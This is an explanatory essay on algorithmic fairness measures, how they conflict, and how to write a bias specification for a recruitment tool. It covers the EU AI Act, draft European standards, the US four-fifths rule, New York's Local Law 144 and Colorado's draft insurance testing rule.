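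Real tools may lose much less. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined models for four programmes that had too few resources to help everyone in need. One model predicted which people with mental health needs in a Kansas county were likely to return to jail, so that staff could offer help to 500 of them. The others predicted housing violations in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador, and which requests for classroom funding would fall short. Every model began with a sizeable disparity in true positive rates. In the Kansas project, the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others.

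The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise true positive rates, then tested the cut-offs on later data. The disparities shrank considerably, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

They suggest that scarcity partly explains this. When a programme can help only a few people, many of those just above and just below the cut-off need help, so exchanging some for others loses little accuracy. They expect larger losses where a programme selects more people, or where a model predicts much less accurately for one group. Most employers also have few places to fill, so the finding may apply to hiring, although none of the four projects involved it.

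The study does not contradict the theorems, because it equalised only the true positive rate. It measured precision for everyone selected together, which can stay the same while precision rises in one group and falls in another.

Equalizing error rates can also hurt the people it is supposed to help, as Sharad Goel points out in the summary of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. Suppose the table described loans instead of interviews, with "qualified" meaning able to repay. Matching the error rates would then give loans to 120 more people in group B who could not repay them, and to no additional people who could.

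### Are these measures conditions of fairness?

The conflict would matter less if fairness did not require most of these measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary case to argue that it does not. Everyone receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Hedden also supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

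| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The program takes no account of the rooms, and no other program could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, although it fails equal selection, equal error rates and equal precision. The base rates are equal, but room B has more coins that are hard to predict, and this causes the failures. If a fair program can fail a measure, that measure is not a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden considers eleven measures, and his argument rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions. It therefore does not vindicate Northpointe's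 appeal to equal precision. It gives more support to a separate defence of COMPAS by Anthony Flores and colleagues, who found that its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants.

An obvious objection is that race is nothing like a randomly assigned room. Hedden agrees, but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. This is logically correct, but a tester seldom needs a condition that holds for every imaginable program. Hedden also allows that failing one of these measures may be evidence of unfairness. That evidence is much stronger when the groups are men and women applying for a job than when they are people with coins in two different rooms.

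Several philosophers have defended error rates as measures of fairness for real social groups. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the measures are not necessary for every system, but argues that they might be for some of the most widely used ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood may therefore have no way to show a lender that they are reliable. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if a trait such as race leads to different prospects for people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If being qualified is the only thing that justifies an interview, this principle supports equal error rates.

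Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim by defenders of calibration that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 30%, 30% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, but that within each sex, 40% of the older applicants and 20% of the younger ones are. The score is calibrated by sex, but it understates an older woman's chance of being qualified.

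Calibration is also too easy to achieve. A tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20% would be calibrated within both groups. With a cut-off of 40%, it would interview all of group A and nobody from group B, without assessing any individual application. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and I think this example shows that it isn't.

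### Base rates can be wrong or unjust

The theorems take base rates as given, but the records used to calculate those rates may be wrong. Chouldechova notes that the COMPAS data include only the reoffending that authorities caught, not all reoffending. In the FBI figures she cites, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 400 in one group and 250 in the other. The recorded base rates are 40% and 25%, although the true rate is 50% in both. A tester who relied on the records might excuse a gap in error rates as mathematically unavoidable when policing had caused it.

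Accurate base rates can result from injustice. Perhaps only 20% of group B is qualified because its members had less access to training. Philosophers disagree about how a fair tool should treat such a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Benjamin Eva's view that average scores should mirror the base rates, since it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The encyclopedia objects that fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences, as airports do when they screen every passenger's bag.

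Hedden suggests that the best remedy may lie outside the tool. A government could offset the burden of a congestion charge on poor drivers by cutting taxes for low earners. It could likewise pay for training in group B and leave the recruitment tool unchanged. This is sensible where somebody has the power and the will to do it, but Hedden acknowledges that developers often have no control over such policies. An employer choosing a tool this year cannot wait for a national training programme and still has to decide which disparities to accept.

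### What this requires of a standard

A standard cannot reasonably require equality on every measure, because no useful but imperfect tool could pass when base rates differ between groups. The standard therefore has to specify which measure it limits, and the law does not always settle that choice. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but does not specify how to measure bias.

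The standard also has to give a reason for its choice of measure, so that people can dispute a certificate based on it. The theorems show that the measures conflict, but not which one to prioritize. In the COMPAS dispute, the reason for limiting false positives is that each one may keep somebody in jail needlessly. That reason would not apply if a high score led only to an offer of help. The reason for equal precision is that a judge should not have to know a defendant's race to interpret a high-risk label.

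Anyone writing a standard that limits more than one measure should use Chouldechova's equation to check that a useful tool could meet all the limits at once. For example, a standard might require equal precision and also require that neither group's false positive rate be more than 1.25 times the other's. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, a tool could comply only by giving qualified people in group A less than a third of the chance of being selected that qualified people in group B have.

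## Deciding which biases matter for a product

A standard that limits a fairness measure also has to name the groups to compare and the property that the tool should detect, and both depend on the product. For example, trouble with regional accents matters in a tool that scores recorded interviews, but not in one that reads application forms. Someone therefore has to decide which biases are unwanted in each product and so must stay within a limit. These decisions form a bias specification, a written list of the biases, groups, measures and limits for one product, fixed before testing.

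Suppose a private bus company wants to use the recruitment tool to choose which applicants for driving jobs to interview. European law and several published procedures are relevant to what the tool's specification should contain.

### What European law and the published procedures require

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit, education and welfare. Article 10, quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any it finds. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A legal analysis, *It's complicated* (2025), adds that the provider must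 document how it tests for bias. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against biased outputs feeding back into the system's training.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A model already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. A bus company that buys a tool in 2028 could therefore get one that the Act never required anyone to examine for bias.

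A draft European standard, prEN 18283, should fill much of the gap the Act leaves on how to measure bias. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that providers who follow it comply with the requirements it covers. In the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the scope includes any bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) do not want, "according to their specification".

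The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) describes its main requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They record all of this in a "bias profile", part of the system's technical documentation. The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. That is a weakness, because biased outputs harm people through those outcomes.

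Organisations can already use procedures published by other bodies. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the final draft of the specification ISO/IEC TS 12791. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, so it fits a recruitment tool but not a chatbot. *Standardised bias?* points out that the European version is a technical specification, not a standard. The engineers' association IEEE has its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024, under which developers also record their decisions in a bias profile.

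Two national documents give more practical help. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) is a methodology written for Estonia's justice ministry, and the country's equality commissioner publishes it with a spreadsheet to fill in. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has checklists for each phase of a project and makes only recommendations.

| Document | How users find the biases | What they decide for themselves |
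|---|---|---|
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Start from the groups in Article 21, then name the risks | The measures and tolerances, with reasons |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Identify the people with a stake in the system and what they need | The acceptance criteria, at the start of the project |
| Estonian methodology | Describe each use of the AI and the people it affects, then assess the threats | How serious each threat is, in numbers or in words |
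| Danish specification | Answer questions for each project phase and group of people | Which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral |

The Danish document deliberately gives no guidance on what is fair. That suits an organisation that wants to find its biases, but a buyer learns little from a seller's claim to have followed the document. The European draft is more demanding because a provider must give reasons that an inspector can check. The seven steps below combine the useful parts of these procedures.

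### 1. State the use and the people it affects

The description "scores job applications" is too vague to test, because the same tool might work well for bus drivers and badly for accountants. A better description is "chooses the 50 applications that a recruiter reads for each full-time bus driving job".

Bogdanov and colleagues also separate a system's direct goal from its indirect goal. Here the direct goal is to produce a shortlist, and the indirect goal is to find safe and reliable drivers. The company should write down both, because a tool can produce a shortlist efficiently without finding good drivers.

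The list of affected people should include more than the tool's users. Danish Standards distinguishes people whom a system affects directly from those it affects indirectly. In its insurance example, a system settles some customers' claims, and the results change other customers' terms. In the bus company's case, the tool directly affects applicants and indirectly affects passengers, who have to travel with the drivers it helps to select.

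A description of a product's use can easily reflect only the maker's point of view. Napolitano recounts an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job adverts on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics, although the adverts did not target either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people who are most interested, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine.

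Showing adverts for mechanic jobs mostly to men can look like success if the system's use is defined as "show people adverts they will like", but not if it is defined as "tell people about jobs", because many women never hear about the work. Equality bodies in France and the Netherlands both found the system discriminatory. A definition of use may be making this mistake if it mentions the customer but not the people the system makes decisions about.

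### 2. Trace how a biased output would harm someone

The next step is to trace a biased output to the loss it would cause someone. In the bus company's case, the tool might give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. A woman who spent three years caring for her children would then fall outside the top 50, no recruiter would read her application, and she would lose the chance of a job she could do well.

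The harm depends on how people use the output. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether a person simply confirms the system's recommendation, weighs it with other information, or leaves the decision to the system. A low score may do little damage if recruiters read every application carefully, but if they read only the top 50, no one reads the application ranked 51st.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend drawing such a chain as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the bus company, one path would run from sex to career gaps, then to the score, then to the interview. The diagram shows that deleting applicants' sex from the records would leave this path open. Several diagrams can usually fit the same data, so the company also needs advice from people who know the subject, such as drivers and recruiters.

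Sometimes the right decision is not to use the tool. Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the diagram. Using an algorithm would then hide a problem that needs a more basic change.

An analysis that lists only "lower accuracy for women" or damage to the company's reputation is incomplete because it leaves out what the affected person would lose. Without that, it is hard to choose a suitable measure later.

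### 3. List the groups at risk

To decide which biases matter, a company can start from the grounds of discrimination the law prohibits or from the people its product could harm. The grounds prohibited by Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights include sex, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the words "any ground such as" leave the list open. ISO/IEC defines an at-risk group as people whom unwanted bias can harm, and notes that new groups can emerge once a system is in use.

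The bus company should use both approaches. The legal list keeps it from overlooking a group just because nobody on the team belongs to it. The harm analysis adds groups the law does not name, such as people returning to work after caring for relatives.

The harm analysis can also help the company choose which combinations of groups to test. If career gaps lower scores, and older women are more likely to have long gaps, the company should test older women separately even if it tests few other combinations.

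A group defined in law may differ from the group recorded in the data. Grazioso and colleagues distinguish a protected ground, such as ethnic origin, from the attribute that represents it in a database, which may be missing or guessed. For example, a company that records nationality and treats it as ethnic origin will miss discrimination against minority citizens.

The company may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin or health, to find the bias. The European Parliament and Council added an article to the AI Act that allows companies to use such data in exceptional cases, even if they only use a high-risk system, provided that other data, such as synthetic records, would be inadequate. The company must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first.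 These special rules do not cover data on sex or age.

It is a mistake to test only the groups that are easy to count. A specification probably has this flaw if its groups exactly match the columns in the applicant database.

### 4. Check whether the target is biased

The target is what a system learns to predict. Developers often have no record of what they care about, so they use a substitute as the target. If the substitute is biased against a group, the system can predict it accurately and still treat that group unfairly.

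*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a program that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this type score about 200 million people a year. This one used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

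The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. They looked at how ill patients with the same score were and how much their care cost.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic illnesses, at the score for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

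A test based on costs would have passed the program, because patients with the same score cost about the same. But at any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in reaching care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

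To show how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation did not retrain the program, and it brought in only Black patients from below the cutoff, although some white patients there may also have been sicker than those above it.

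The researchers also trained three new programs on different targets, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Among the top 3% of scores, the Black share was 14.1% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, though the effect was much smaller than in the simulation.

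The patients whom the illness-based program ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based program's highest-ranked patients. But they also had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%. An insurer that mainly wants to save money might prefer the cost-based program, but a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients should not.

Doctors' judgment did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the scheme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The manufacturer, however, confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a remedy. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and a target that combined health and cost reduced this gap by 84%.

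The bus company has several possible targets, none of them perfect. Past hiring decisions and supervisors' ratings may reflect prejudice, and passengers may complain more readily about drivers from some groups. Accident records look more objective, but drivers on difficult night routes may have more accidents, and managers may give those routes to new or unpopular staff.

The company can check a target by taking people with the same score and comparing their results on a second measure that is unlikely to share the target's flaw, such as a road test by an outside examiner. If women who score 70 pass more often than men who score 70, the target probably understates women's ability. The company should also give the road test to some low-scoring applicants, or it will learn nothing about the good drivers it rejects.

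Using the same record as both the target and the reference outcome is a mistake. An error in the record then affects both the predictions and the test, so the test cannot reveal it. A specification that lists a single data source for both is a sign of this mistake.

### 5. Choose a measure that matches the harm

Once the harm is clear, the choice of measure is usually easier.

| Harm | Measure to compare between groups |
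|---|---|
| A good driver does not get an interview | True positive rate |
| Hardly anyone from a group gets an interview, whatever the reason | Selection rate |
| Shortlisted applicants from one group are less likely to be good drivers, so recruiters learn to discount them | Precision |

When two harms call for conflicting measures, the company has to decide which harm is worse. Grazioso and colleagues give a medical example where comparing how often a program diagnoses an illness in men and women is clearly unsuitable, because the illness may be more common in one sex. Doctors have more reason to care about the program's errors and whether its diagnoses are equally reliable for both sexes.

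A tester can also choose the right measure and apply it to the wrong comparison. Suppose the tool can invite an applicant, put them on a reserve list or reject them, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. It invites 30 from each. It puts 50 from group A on the reserve list and rejects 20, but puts 20 from group B on the list and rejects 50. A tester who combines the reserve list and rejections into a single "not invited" category will find no disparity. Grazioso and colleagues warn that merging categories in this way can hide differences among them.

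Comparing only similar applicants can also hide a disparity. It seems reasonable to compare men and women with the same qualifications, but also requiring five years of unbroken employment leaves out many of the women whom the tool disadvantages.

A careless team may use its software's default measure, often for every risk in the specification, without justifying the choice for any of them.

### 6. Record what the specification leaves out

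The Danish division of biases into wanted, unwanted and neutral is most useful here. The bus company wants a tool that favours people with a bus driver's licence because the job requires one. It might regard a slight preference for one file format as neutral until it learns that older applicants use the other format more often. The specification should therefore give a reason for each bias the company accepts, so that a later reader can reconsider it.

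A bias that the company has accepted is different from one that it could not test for. For example, it may have no data on applicants' religion. It could still submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a name common among people of a particular religion. Kusner and Loftus accept that such an experiment can rule out names as a source of bias, but warn that it can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. The specification should list names as tested and other effects of religion as unknown.

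A record of reasons may also matter in court. Grazioso and colleagues explain that under EU law on racial equality, a statistical disparity can create a presumption of discrimination, though it does not prove it. The company would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. An explanation of its choices dated before the complaint would be more convincing than one it wrote afterward.

A specification that lists no omissions is almost certainly incomplete.

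### 7. Name who decided

Somebody should sign the specification and be able to defend it. In the Estonian methodology, the system's owner is responsible for describing the system but can delegate the work to a project manager or a technical expert. The description also records the version of the system and the people involved at the time. Danish Standards recommends appointing people for each phase of a project and keeping records so that others can hold them to account.

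Deciding which biases matter is difficult when one company sells a tool and another uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the provider of a recruitment system sets its own fairness norm and states that the system meets it. The norm requires every minority group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The example raises the question of whether the employer's staff, who have to oversee the system, are bound by the provider's idea of fairness.

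The provider of a hiring tool knows the tool, but the employer knows the job, the applicants and what happens after the tool produces a score. The provider should therefore write a general specification of which biases matter, and the employer should adapt it to each job. A named person should sign for each company. Otherwise, when a rejected applicant complains, the employer and the provider may blame each other.

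### Can the maker be trusted to choose?

One objection to this procedure is that companies will choose the biases that suit them. In the original hiring example, precision and the true positive rate were equal for groups A and B, but the selection rate differed. The tool's maker could set limits on the first two and leave out the selection rate.

The AI Act limits a company's choice of which biases to look for, because it must include those that lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not it considers them unwanted. Fixing the tolerances before testing also helps, since it stops a company from relaxing them after a bad result, but the company could still run private tests before writing the specification. Requiring companies to justify each measure is a better safeguard, because a critic can ask why a company that worries about excluding a group has not limited the selection rate.

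This safeguard works only if critics can see the specification. Napolitano objects that under the European draft, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants have no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose or what disparity it considers acceptable. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before release.

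One reply is that affected people can take part in the decision. Kusner and Loftus say these people are best placed to advise on difficult ethical questions and historical context. They cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by bail and detention algorithms to speak at academic conferences, which led to closer collaboration with researchers. They also propose a rotating panel of affected people and experts from several fields. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. They note that the AI Act encourages participation in assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights only "where appropriate".

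Participation is a good remedy if participants can change the specification, which speaking at a conference does not let them do. The bus company could show its draft to a trade union, a disability organisation and some former applicants, let them propose additional biases, and publish a written answer to each proposal. This would make it much harder for the company to leave out an inconvenient bias without anyone noticing. The choice still would not be neutral, because the company would decide whom to invite, and a union of current drivers may not represent people trying to become drivers.

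As Napolitano describes it, the European draft does not fully answer the objection. It makes companies explain their choices, but mostly to themselves and to regulators. Those explanations would be more useful if companies published them and outsiders checked them.

### A specification for the bus company

The specification below applies the seven steps to the bus company's tool. The limits are blank because setting them requires a separate judgment about how large a disparity is acceptable.

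| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Applicant screening tool, version 3 |
| Use | Chooses the 50 applications that a recruiter reads for each full-time bus driving job; not for other jobs, promotion or dismissal |
| People affected | Applicants, recruiters and passengers |
| Target | Completing the company's driver training |
| Targets rejected | Supervisors' ratings and passenger complaints, because both may reflect prejudice |
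| Reference outcome | Road test by outside examiners, for a random sample of applicants with high and low scores |
| Wanted bias | Preference for people with a bus driver's licence, which the job requires |
| Not tested | Religion, except through names; sexual orientation (no data); disability (too few applicants) |
| People consulted | Drivers' union, disability organisation, former applicants; written answers attached |
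| Decided by | Provider's head of product and bus company's head of recruitment (names and signatures) |
| Date fixed | Before testing: ______ |
| Review | After any change to the tool, the job or the way recruiters use the scores |

| Unwanted bias and its harm | Groups | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores for career gaps, so good drivers get no interview | Women and men; under 50 and 50 or over; the four combinations | True positive rate | ______ |
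| Low scores for language mistakes that do not affect driving, so good drivers get no interview | Native speakers of the local language and others | True positive rate | ______ |
| Few interviews for ethnic minorities, which keeps them out of the job | Ethnic groups, as applicants describe themselves | Selection rate | ______ |
| A less reliable shortlist for one sex, so recruiters discount its members | Women and men | Precision | ______ |

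## Limits used in hiring, credit and insurance

The limits in the bus company's specification are still blank, and the company might look for a figure that regulators already use. The best-known one comes from US hiring, and Colorado's insurance regulator drafted another. US credit rules never set a figure, so some lenders instead search for a model that works equally well but produces a smaller disparity.

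### The four-fifths rule in hiring

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Adverse impact here means a disparity large enough to raise the question of indirect discrimination.

The recruitment tool in the original hiring example has a ratio of 0.4, half the rule's minimum of 0.8. To reach that minimum with group A's results unchanged, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 200.

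*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the figure to 1971, when a panel of 32 professionals set it for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

SHRM's *Avoiding Adverse Impact in Employment Practices* describes the four-fifths rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. Under the Guidelines, an employer with a ratio below 0.8 can keep its procedure by validating it, which means producing evidence that it measures or predicts how well people do the job. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or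 if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A seller therefore can't prove that a tool is lawful by showing a ratio of 0.85.

An employer can apply the rule without deciding who was really qualified, which is both its great advantage and its main weakness. Suppose the employer keeps group A's results and picks 400 people from group B by lottery. The ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes. But a qualified person in group B has a 40% chance of an interview, compared with 80% in group A, and most of the people selected from group B are unqualified.

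An employer would have little reason to do this on purpose, but a developer could do something similar by accident. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule* that the agencies examine whether a practice has already caused a disadvantage, while developers who use the ratio as a fairness measure train a model to achieve it. Raghavan and Kim warn that this makes the ratio easier to game. A model trained to reach 0.8 can do so by selecting any members of group B, including those it has the least information about.

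The result also depends on where the employer measures. If a tool passes with a ratio of 0.85 and the interviews that follow also have a ratio of 0.85, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which fails. A tool can also fail while the whole process passes, if the tool rejects too many women and interviewers make up for it. The Guidelines mostly apply to the whole process, so the agencies would usually not act against an employer for using such a tool. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed people eliminated by a discriminatory test to sue even though the final results were balanced.

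### New York's published ratios

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination case.

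For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 50, all of them could be men, and the published summary would not show it. The required categories also leave out age and disability.

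Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices about their tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

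Enforcement has done little to resolve the uncertainty. New York City's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), they found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied largely on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who never receive a notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

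The law requires every auditor to calculate the ratio in the same way, which would let readers compare tools if the results were available. A better version of the law could keep this requirement.

### Colorado's two-part test for life insurers

Colorado passed a law in 2021 to stop insurers from discriminating unfairly through their use of outside data and algorithms. In September 2023 its insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It covered insurers that supplement an applicant's medical and financial details with data such as credit scores, shopping habits or home ownership. For decisions to approve or refuse an application, the test had four steps:

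1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, because insurers rarely ask for it.
2. Compare the approval rates of Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with that of white applicants. The insurer may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.
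3. If the difference is significant, check whether it is at least five percentage points. Stop if it is smaller.
4. If it is five points or more, find out which pieces of outside data contribute to it, and correct the problem.

The test has two conditions because each makes up for a weakness in the other. For a large insurer with 100,000 applicants in each group, a difference between 90% and 89.5% would be statistically significant, although it affects only one person in 200. The five-point condition rules out gaps that small. A small insurer might see a ten-point gap that is due only to chance, and the significance condition is meant to rule out such gaps.

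The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the draft's aim but objected to much of its method. It warned that statistical significance depends heavily on sample size, so the test may be unreliable for small companies. For example, if an insurer approves 45 of 50 white applicants and 40 of 50 Black applicants, the ten-point gap is not significant, and the insurer can stop testing even though it has too few applicants to tell whether it treats the groups alike. The draft partly addresses this by adding each new year's applications to the earlier ones, but a small insurer could need many years to collect enough.

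The actuaries also pointed out that different ways of estimating race can lead to different conclusions. Mistaken estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, a gap of six points. If a fifth of the people it labels Black are white, that group's approval rate will appear to be 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 90% = 85.2%. The measured gap is then 4.8 points, just under the limit.

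Another objection was that the draft did not let insurers adjust for health history in the second step, although health is central to life insurance. This matters less than it may seem, because leaving health out would not by itself mark any insurer as discriminating. It would send more insurers to the fourth step, where the analysis includes medical information.

The fourth step is the draft's weakest part. The insurer would build two statistical models of its decisions, one without race and one with it. If the weight on any piece of outside data differed between the models, the draft would treat that data as unfairly discriminatory. The actuaries noted that adding a variable to such a model often changes the other weights. Because the draft set no minimum size for the change, an insurer that reached this step would almost certainly fail, even if the data contributed hardly anything to the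 gap.

The draft also included a price test. An insurer failed it if a group's premium for each $1,000 of cover differed significantly from that of white customers and was at least 5% above the average for all policies. Comparing with the average understates disparities for large groups, because those groups' own premiums raise the average. If white customers hold 60% of policies and pay $1.00, and another group holds 40% and pays $1.06, the average is about $1.02. The second group pays 6% more than white customers but only 3.5% more than the average, so the insurer passes.

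Colorado never adopted the draft. The life insurers' trade body offered its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), but that did not lead to a rule either. Insurers still had to describe their testing in annual reports, so the regulator waived the requirement. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused only the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. In June 2026 the regulator extended the waiver until testing rules exist, and it now also covers car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the law passed, Colorado's insurers have no official limit to meet and do not have to report whether they have tested for bias.

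### Where the rules disagree

The same disparity can pass one rule and fail another. The table applies three rules to four pairs of selection or approval rates. It leaves out the Guidelines' exceptions to the four-fifths ratio and the Colorado draft's adjustments for age and other factors.

| Rates in the two groups | Ratio | Gap | Statistically significant? | Below four-fifths? | Further testing under Colorado's draft? |
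|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 46%, with 10,000 people per group | 0.92 | 4 points | Yes | No | No |
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 15 points | No | Yes | No |
| 2% and 1.5%, with 10,000 people per group | 0.75 | 0.5 points | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% and 80%, with 1,000 people per group | 0.89 | 10 points | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, 400 fewer people from the second group got the favourable decision, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Yet the ratio and the gap don't trigger the other two rules. In the second row, selecting one more person from the second group would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 and change the result under the four-fifths rule.

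The last two rows differ because one rule limits the ratio between the rates and the other limits the gap. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% are typical of a popular job with thousands of applicants, where rates are too low for the gap to exceed five points. Approval rates of 90% and 80% are more typical of insurance. They pass the four-fifths rule, although members of the second group are twice as likely to be refused (20% against 10%).

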